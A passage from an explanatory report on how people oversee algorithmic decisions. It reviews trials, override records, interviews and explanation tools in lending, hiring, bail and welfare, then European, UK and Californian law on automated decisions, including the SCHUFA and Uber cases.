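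The researchers built two models with the same inputs and similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, because it would have been unethical to give applicants worse scores on purpose. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If they relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

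Which model scored an applicant did not meaningfully affect the decision, even when the two scores were far apart. Reviewers also read essays, references and details of the applicant's background, which seems to have protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between models. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result from a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

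But officers would have produced the same result if they had ignored the score altogether, which would have protected them from its errors but also made it useless to them. Since neither model was known to be wrong about a particular applicant, the trial also can't show whether officers would have caught a mistake. No later event proves an admissions decision right or wrong the way a missed payment does for a loan.

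### Comparing the trials

| Trial | What the person might know that the model did not | What people saw | What they could change | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Rumours, calls, customers' plans | Score and credit line | One customer's credit line | Late payment, credit scores, orders |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Their own first judgement of the case | Recommendation, with or without a rationale | One loan decision | Correct approvals and refusals |
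| *1 + 1 > 2?* | Links between overlooked details | Less or more information, with or without an explanation | One loan decision | Default rate |
| DeStefano and colleagues | Experience of stores and products | Advice from a readable or an unreadable model | Quantities sent to stores | Acceptance and performance |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Likely demand for products with little history | Forecast inputs | Those inputs | Profit |
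| Jansen and colleagues | Probably little | Loan applications | The whole decision, or nothing | Profit and default rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Professional experience | The AI's advice | The advice given to customers | Advice-taking and customers' gains |
| Lee and colleagues | Essays, references, the university's priorities | A score from one of two models | The admission decision | Whether a higher score raised the chance of admission |

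The lending results are easiest to reconcile using the second column. People improved on a model when they had facts it lacked, or enough information to notice that its reasoning was wrong. An explanation alone provided neither. In a laboratory experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), people tended to give a model's advice the same weight whether or not their private information was useful. Telling them which inputs the model had considered reduced this mistake. The credit manager might therefore benefit from a simple note that the score does not include news about the customer's clients, even without seeing the model's curves or weights.

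Staff could not change how the model worked in any of these trials, though the car-parts staff came closest by changing its inputs. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about overriding a model but very little about steering one. An experiment on steering would have to let some credit managers edit part of the model, such as the penalty for late payment, and follow every customer the edit affected.

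Whether oversight appears to work can also depend on the choice of measure. In the slider experiment, a credit manager who wins orders by accepting slower payers does badly on one measure and well on another. Profit would be a better measure for the wholesaler if the wholesaler waits long enough to count the bad debts, but it would still leave out the joinery's interest in a fair hearing and a correct record.

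Short trials also leave it unclear whether people will keep using a tool as they did at first. In a pilot at the clothing chain Zara, managers who followed an algorithm's advice on clearance prices increased clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Insight, a business school's publication. After the company introduced the tool worldwide, managers began to ignore its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time.

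## What records, surveys and interviews show about oversight at work

Zara's managers gradually moved away from the pricing tool after the pilot, when nobody was running a trial. Most overseers work outside trials. Researchers can find out what they do by studying the records that organisations already keep or by asking the people involved. The records usually lack the information needed to tell whether an override was right.

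### The orders nobody shipped

Suppose the wholesaler's credit manager overrides the model on 50 orders of $40,000 each in a year. The manager ships 30 orders that the model would have held, and three of those customers never pay. The manager also holds 20 orders that the model would have shipped. As before, a paid order earns $4,000 and an unpaid one loses $40,000.

The first group is easy to score, with $108,000 of profit against $120,000 of losses. The second group's result is unknown because the timber was never shipped, so the table shows the manager's effect on profit under two guesses about those 20 customers.

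| | If 1 of the 20 would have defaulted | If 4 of the 20 would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 orders released | −$12,000 | −$12,000 |
| 20 orders blocked | −$36,000 | +$96,000 |
| Total | −$48,000 | +$84,000 |

One way to estimate how often the blocked customers would have paid is to assume they would have paid as often as similar customers who got their timber. This fails if the manager knew something that wasn't in the records. For example, if the manager blocked an order because of a rumour about the customer's biggest client, customers with the same records but no such rumour are a poor guide.

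Researchers can learn more when cases reach decision-makers at random. Suppose one manager ships 60 of every 100 orders and six go unpaid, while a more lenient colleague ships 80 and 12 go unpaid. If the lenient manager ships everything the strict one would, the extra 20 orders account for the extra six defaults, a default rate of 30%, so the strict manager was right to block them. A firm with only one manager could instead ship a few randomly chosen orders that the manager wants to block, preferably small ones, and accept the losses to learn how often such orders go unpaid.

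Some decisions have no right answer even in hindsight. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the car maker BMW decides whether to help pay for repairs that the warranty does not cover. If BMW pays 60% of the bill and the owner later buys another BMW, nobody can tell whether 30% would have been enough. The company can check whether its model agrees with past assessors, but those assessors may have been too generous.

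### Loan officers who could overrule the AI

At the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

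The officers used their freedom to depart from the AI's recommendations. The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers set larger credit lines, longer terms and lower interest rates than the AI recommended. Their loans earned 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes lowered the profit in about 43% of cases.

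The AI's figure depends on assumptions about how loans the company never made would have performed. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers with a smaller credit line would have drawn proportionally less and repaid just as reliably. Where the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. Under these assumptions, a larger loan is nearly always more profitable, and loan size was the main source of the officers' extra profit.

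Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company pursues debtors hard, even contacting their relatives. With so few defaults, Chen and colleagues could not test whether officers reduced them, which is the main thing the wholesaler would want to know about its credit manager.

The refused applications are missing too, because data protection law forbids the company to keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because, according to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI would accept, so the missing applicants are mostly people whom both turned down. This is a fair answer for comparing officers with the AI, but the records still leave out good borrowers whom both rejected.

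The differences between types of loan are more informative than the average. The table converts the published effects into profit relative to the AI, in yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
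| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Working days around a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −230 |

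The first three rows measure soft information, and the second is close to the joinery's case. For example, an officer may find out that a borrower was renovating a house during a quarter that looks bad in the model's data. The link with profit need not be causal, though. An officer who has raised a credit line has more to justify in writing, so long comments may go with larger loans, which count as more profitable.

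Chen and colleagues read the rows about other loans and repeated documents as signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But a borrower with several loans is a complicated case regardless of the officer's view of algorithms, and asking to see the accounts might be ordinary diligence when a file looks wrong. The results show where officers added less, but aversion is only one possible reason. The evidence on tiredness is also indirect, because it is based on the time of day and the date.

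Pay seems to have affected officers' decisions. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and until July 2024 its formal evaluation did not explicitly count loan quality. After that, the default rate of an officer's past loans counted as much as the number of approvals. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and hometown ties did less harm. However, officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, as did those working at busy times or with borrowers who had other loans. Perhaps officers who had more to lose from a bad loan trusted themselves more and the AI less. The company also separated the loan department from the sales side at about the same time, so the new bonus may not explain all of these changes.

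### Overruling a forecast, a job test and a bail recommendation

Researchers can usually check sales forecasts against outcomes, because the month's sales become known whether or not anyone has changed the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. Software produced the forecasts, and staff adjusted many by hand. In three of the companies, the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

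Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often did harm. This is probably because people make large changes when they know about something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. Downward adjustments also helped more than upward ones, which suggests wishful thinking about sales. The credit manager would therefore have reason to distrust an urge to raise the joinery's line from $31,000 to $32,000. But in the forecasting experiment described earlier, people accepted a model much more readily when they could adjust its forecasts by a few points, so a firm that bans small changes may lose more in acceptance than it gains in accuracy.

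Hiring records provide less support for letting managers use discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The firms wanted workers to stay because they paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

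Hoffman and colleagues could not see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so they compared managers. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired an applicant rated yellow while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. Across 445 managers, and with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Where firms recorded output per hour, there was no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by being more productive. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff.

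The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all found better jobs would look like one who had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues ran checks to limit this problem but could not remove it. The jobs studied also involve unusually uniform work, so an interviewer may have had little to learn that a questionnaire would miss. The result is also an average, so many individual exceptions could still have been wise.

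A study of American bail judges shows more clearly how much overseers differ. These judges decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial, and they can overrule an algorithm that recommends release or detention. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random.

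The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. This is consistent with the Chinese loan records, where officers did better when they had uncovered information.

A firm that wanted to let only its best 10% of credit managers overrule the model would need many overrides from each manager to identify them. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right. In a team of 24 such people, about six would look talented by luck alone. Over 200 overrides each, luck would almost never produce a 60% success rate, but few credit managers make that many overrides with known outcomes.

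Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Kentucky judges who received predictions of defendants' risk later began to receive recommendations as well. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the repercussions judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on the system's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

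*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) similarly found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably better. A credit manager who has to explain every bad debt to the finance director may react the same way.

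### A fault in Pennsylvania and a category in Poland

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model to score each report of suspected abuse or neglect, and staff decided whether to investigate. For a time the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. Field trials cannot deliberately give staff false advice of this kind. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced.

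Staff had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. They could have done this without noticing an error, by forming their own view of each call and giving it some weight. The comparison also uses the correctly calculated score as its standard, but that score is the model's best estimate and may be wrong about a child.

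From 2014, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories, using the answers to 24 questions in an interview with a clerk. The category determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change it, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons it mentions are lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

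An excellent model would need few corrections, but if even 5% of the categories were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. (The clerks also ran the interviews, so some may have influenced the category through the answers they entered, which the official rate would miss.)

Hotline staff had information the model lacked, because they had spoken to the caller. Polish clerks could learn more about a person too, but only if they had time to go beyond the questionnaire. Hotline staff had also been deciding which reports to investigate long before they had a score. Poland introduced the categories together with the software, so no clerk had years of practice in telling a second-category person from a third-category one. Clerks had no judgement of their own to compare with the computer's result, so they had little reason to disagree with it.

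Needing permission seems to matter less, since hotline staff overruled scores even though a supervisor had to approve. We can't tell from two cases that differ in so many ways which difference mattered most. But the cases do suggest that the wholesaler could take an easy precaution by having the credit manager keep assessing some customers without seeing the score, so that the skill doesn't fade.

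### What lending staff understand about their systems

Records show what overseers decided but rarely why. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on consumer loans in Germany. Ten worked for lenders, and the others came from organisations such as the credit bureau Schufa, the financial regulator and debt counselling services.

The lenders use a traffic-light system. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, and the application goes to a risk analyst, who decides largely independently. Züger and colleagues recommend that other industries adopt this way of handling unclear cases. It directs human effort to cases where the system's output is least certain, much like the earlier proposal to have the credit manager review new customers, but it doesn't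 help when the system gives a clear but wrong answer.

These lending systems applied fixed rules that managers had chosen and IT staff had programmed, with an outside credit score as an important input. None used machine learning, but some of the people who worked with the rules every day called them AI, and some greatly overestimated what they could do. These employees did not know how the rules worked, even though rules are among the most readable kinds of model. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Berlin research institute behind the study, warns that such confusion can lead staff either to accept recommendations uncritically or to doubt them too much.

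Staff were more confident about unusual customers. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another recalled a mortgage for parents on parental leave, which a colleague had said to process manually. In both cases the application form had no place for the relevant fact. The adviser could have spotted the problem from an explanation reading "no income: refuse", and a curve or weight would have added little.

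Discretion could also hurt customers. One adviser complained that some colleagues turn down a sound business because another firm in the same sector once defaulted. The weaker bail judges differed from the better ones in the same way, by overreacting to a striking event.

These accounts are useful for learning how people work around a system, but they are much weaker evidence that the workarounds are good decisions. For example, the people who told interviewers that human judgement was indispensable were employed to judge loans, and nobody counted how many manually approved loans went bad.

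### Who reads the explanations

The German lenders did not use machine learning. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of organisations that did, drew on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. It found that explanations seldom reached the people making business decisions. Engineers were the most common readers, and they used explanations to find faults in a model before release. In some organisations, explanations were a formality, produced because executives had promised them.

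There were exceptions. One organisation gave loan officers a list of the inputs that mattered most to a repayment prediction, and another did the same for insurance risk analysts. But both judged the explanations by their completeness, which only guarantees that the contributions assigned to the inputs add up to the right total. A complete explanation may still not help a loan officer make better decisions.

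Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations generally judged explanations against a domain expert's opinion, and many regarded a close match as the key to success. This comparison makes sense for finding strange behaviour in the model. It is a risky way to choose between explanations, because the one that best matches the expert's beliefs may hide the disagreements between the model and the expert that an overseer most needs to see.

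In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2%. By the firms' own account, then, people remain involved in almost all uses, but the figures do not measure whether those people see explanations or could use them.

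### Tools that business users liked

Some newer projects have designed explanations for domain experts from the start. Among the best documented is one at BMW, where fixed rules handled about half of 688,879 requests for help with repair costs and people had to assess the rest. Haas and colleagues, two of whom worked for BMW, added explanations to a model that recommends what percentage of the bill to pay.

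The researchers first asked 36 assessors, managers and IT specialists which kind of explanation would be useful. Staff preferred a list of the inputs that mattered most, perhaps because BMW's existing rule system had grown so complicated over the years that nobody could follow it. The researchers had expected them to choose rules. In a second survey, 23 people chose between two charts and two short texts. About half of them, and nearly two-thirds of the assessors, picked a text that gave the reasons for and against paying, next to the amount the dealer had requested.

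Busy people will read a modular explanation like this, but it ranks the reasons by their SHAP values without showing how large those values are. An assessor therefore can't tell whether the car's age counted for much more than its mileage or only slightly more. The ranking is also somewhat unstable. When the researchers made small changes to inputs such as mileage and labour costs, the two most important inputs usually stayed the same, but the top five changed in about half of the test cases.

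Respondents agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would help them perform better, but nobody measured whether their performance improved. To find out, Haas and colleagues would have had to give assessors some recommendations known to be bad, which is difficult when no payment is provably right. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that greater trust can turn into over-reliance, and suggest monitoring whether assessors start to always or never agree with the model.

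Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues (2022) measured a limited kind of performance in *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics*, a study of IBM's process-mining software, which analyses records of how work moves through a company. They showed 20 people, 15 from an IT company and the rest students, a dashboard that predicted the cost of closing bank accounts. The dashboard listed "influencers", such as the bank having requested the closure, which lowered the predicted cost by 2.12 euros on average.

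After an eight-minute video, participants scored 86% on 18 tasks, such as finding the main influencer in a case and saying whether it raised or lowered the prediction. They did worst, at 58%, when explaining an influencer called "Current Cost > 18.82". The developers had created this input to make the model more accurate, and it did not correspond to anything in the original records. Several other difficulties came from the screen layout, but this one came from the input itself, because people can check an input only if it stands for something they recognise from their work.

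Galanti and colleagues conclude that users can understand the explanations, and the scores reasonably support this. But none of the tasks required participants to judge whether a prediction was wrong or decide what to do about an expensive case. Participants in the apartment experiments could also read their model's parts but still missed its mistake.

A third set of user evaluations comes from *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in 2025. It covers power plants, a mining company, pulp mills and electronics makers. Operators at a German power plant wanted the AI to raise alarms and leave the decisions to them. They rated feature importance as the most helpful explanation, since it could direct a colleague to the part of the plant where the trouble was. The colleague could then easily verify the explanation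 by inspecting that part.

Other explanations were less successful. In the mining case, some users did not understand a shaded band showing a forecast's uncertainty, and were confused when the screen laid a past episode over the current data. Operators also tended to think about causes, but feature importance often reflects correlation, and they cannot work out from a correlation which valve to turn.

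The guidebook reports opinions from these evaluations but no error rates. Operators' views are good evidence on whether a tool suits a control room and will be used. But in the laboratory, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from following bad advice. A firm that picks the explanation its staff like best may therefore pick one that does less to prevent these mistakes.

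### From a complaint to a better model

The EXPLAIN Project also tried to let users correct the models, which makes it one of the few sources on steering in real workplaces. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so an operator who reports a mistake may see it again during the same shift. The guidebook recommends showing people what their feedback has changed, because otherwise they have little reason to keep giving it.

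Operators often did not distinguish between the model and the software that explained it, so somebody has to find out which was wrong before acting on a complaint. If a post-hoc explanation attributes a prediction to the wrong sensor, the prediction may still be right, and retraining the model could make it worse.

Experienced operators also disagree, and may label similar situations differently. The guidebook suggests giving more weight to feedback from experienced people, combining several opinions, or having an expert review corrections before they reach the model. Züger and colleagues found that staff at lenders often lacked an overview of the whole process. They similarly propose appointing one person to oversee it and keep everyone else informed, much as the MYCIN team put one person in charge of its rules.

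## Laws, court rulings and inquiries into failed oversight

Firms can mostly choose who, if anyone, corrects their models, but the law restricts that choice for some decisions about people. In 1978, France barred its courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The current European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

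Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

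These rights belong to people, not companies, so the joinery's owner has them as a sole trader but not if the joinery is a limited company, even though the network would score both the same way. The examples below assume a sole trader.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review under these rules. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision counts as "solely automated". If it does, review after the decision can be one of the safeguards the law requires. The credit manager does the first kind of review when weighing the joinery's order before refusing it, and the second when reconsidering the refusal after the owner complains.

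A firm can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person in the decision, so it has a reason to do this as cheaply as possible. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, under which a reviewer who approves every score without examining it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

### When the score is already the decision

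The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the inputs and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether this argument was correct.

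The Court reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.
2. "Decision" is a broad term, and can include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
3. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically.
4. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though SCHUFA had no say over the loan.
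5. Any other reading would leave a gap. The bank would owe the applicant an explanation that it could not give, because it did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but would owe nothing.

A score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a credit score can count as the decision even when the person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise. A firm can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by showing that its credit manager is allowed to depart from the score. If the manager hardly ever does, Credit2B may have made the decision when it calculated the score of 62.

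The ruling creates a difficulty for very accurate models, because a manager who is right to follow one in nearly every case is also drawing strongly on it. Where one of the exceptions applies, treating the score as an automated decision and providing the safeguards would be more honest than telling the manager to override more often.

### What the explanation has to contain

The Court ruled on Article 15 in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. The customer asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to give more details, citing trade secrets.

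The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people use their right to contest the decision. The customer was therefore entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's own data to reach the result. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

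The Court also limited the use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that wants to keep something confidential must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied these principles three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

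A modular explanation seems well suited to this standard. In the additive version, late payments lower the joinery's score by 14 points, so Credit2B could tell the owner, "If you had paid on time last spring, your score would have been 76." The owner can understand and dispute this.

Yet it does not explain why the timber is still in the yard. Even a score of 76 would give a credit line of only $38,000, so the wholesaler's software would still have held the $40,000 order. The owner needs to know that a score of 80 would release it. Credit2B can explain the score, but a complete answer also needs the rule for releasing orders, which only the wholesaler knows.

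The words "actually applied" also make the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter. SHAP values may not show how different data would have affected the result, so a lender would do better to change the data and rerun the model.

### Two organisations responsible for one bias

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that advise a person, if they are "high-risk". These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits.

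Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. They can do so if the decision affects them significantly and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

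Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those dates.

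Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article on deployers doesn't mention automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. Credit2B can improve its screen and instructions, but only the wholesaler can give a tired manager with 7,000 customers the time to check them.

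Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty. Because the Act emphasizes this bias, they think the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include whatever overseers need to resist it. They also expect many providers to meet the duty by just displaying a notice, which they think should not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers supports their worry, because a biased model still influenced professionals who had read a warning about discrimination.

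But their reading would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the manager may have considered the score carefully and agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. Time stamps could show that the manager approved 40 refusals in four minutes.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider calls a hiring system fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The provider's own standard makes this unfair, but the overseer may disagree, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics. (With numbers this small, one more woman would make the two rates equal.)

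The Act may also encourage the opposite mistake, which is to override a system too often. A cautious provider could have its system mark its outputs as uncertain so that overseers override more of them. Some of those outputs would be correct, and overriding them would harm the deployer and its customers.

Laux and Ruschemeier find another gap in the Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only check an assessment that a person has already completed. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and automation bias can make such a system more influential than it looks. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a system that scores a sole trader's credit would not qualify.

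Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being written for the EU AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, organisations would test each oversight arrangement on its own users, though Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing. Even full compliance with Articles 14 and 26 of the Act would not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. After the SCHUFA ruling, a decision may still count as automated if a well-trained manager follows the score closely.

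### Britain and California

Britain moved away from the European rule on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A firm may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

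A British wholesaler could therefore let its software refuse the joinery's order without anyone checking it first, as long as the joinery's owner could get a person to review the refusal afterwards. This gives firms less reason to pretend that somebody reviews every case beforehand. It also makes review after a complaint more important, though such review helps only customers who complain.

The safeguards still depend on whether a decision is solely automated, which under the new law means that it lacks "meaningful human involvement". *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* notes that anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment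 were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that they did not realise it. An employer that wrongly believes a person is deciding will not offer the safeguards, though 30 employers are too few to estimate how common this mistake is.

California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The state's privacy regulator has also written rules for significant decisions in areas such as lending and employment, with duties that apply from January 2027. The rules set an unusually concrete test of human involvement, under which the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A credit manager who sees only the score would fail the second requirement.

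### Uber's drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, for cutting drivers off from its platform between 2018 and 2022 without involving human reviewers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

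Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that the software closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

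Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That number covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers the software affected. Uber also said that these suspensions were usually short and that a person reviewed each case before any permanent removal. This doesn't address the finding about the suspensions themselves, which stopped drivers' income before anybody had looked at the case.

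The case shows that regulators will punish a firm severely for leaving people out of decisions, but it doesn't show how much human involvement would have been enough. The authority had addressed that question in draft guidance in March 2025. Under the guidance, according to the trade news site PPC Land, reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a firm could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act.

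### When a reviewer is only nominal

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee of MPs and peers received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, and it wants stronger rules on automated decisions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's view that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

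Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need time and permission to act on their view. Together these demands come close to the conditions of causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Independence may be the hardest to achieve. A firm that wanted independent review might hide the score until the credit manager had recorded an opinion, as in some of the laboratory experiments.

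The committee's conclusions are recommendations based on testimony rather than measurements of reviewers' work. The government should have replied by 14 November 2026 but had not by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

Most of these tests concern how a person reviews a decision. The EDPS (2025) instead calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose three managers each review 1,000 orders, and the model is wrong on 20 of them.

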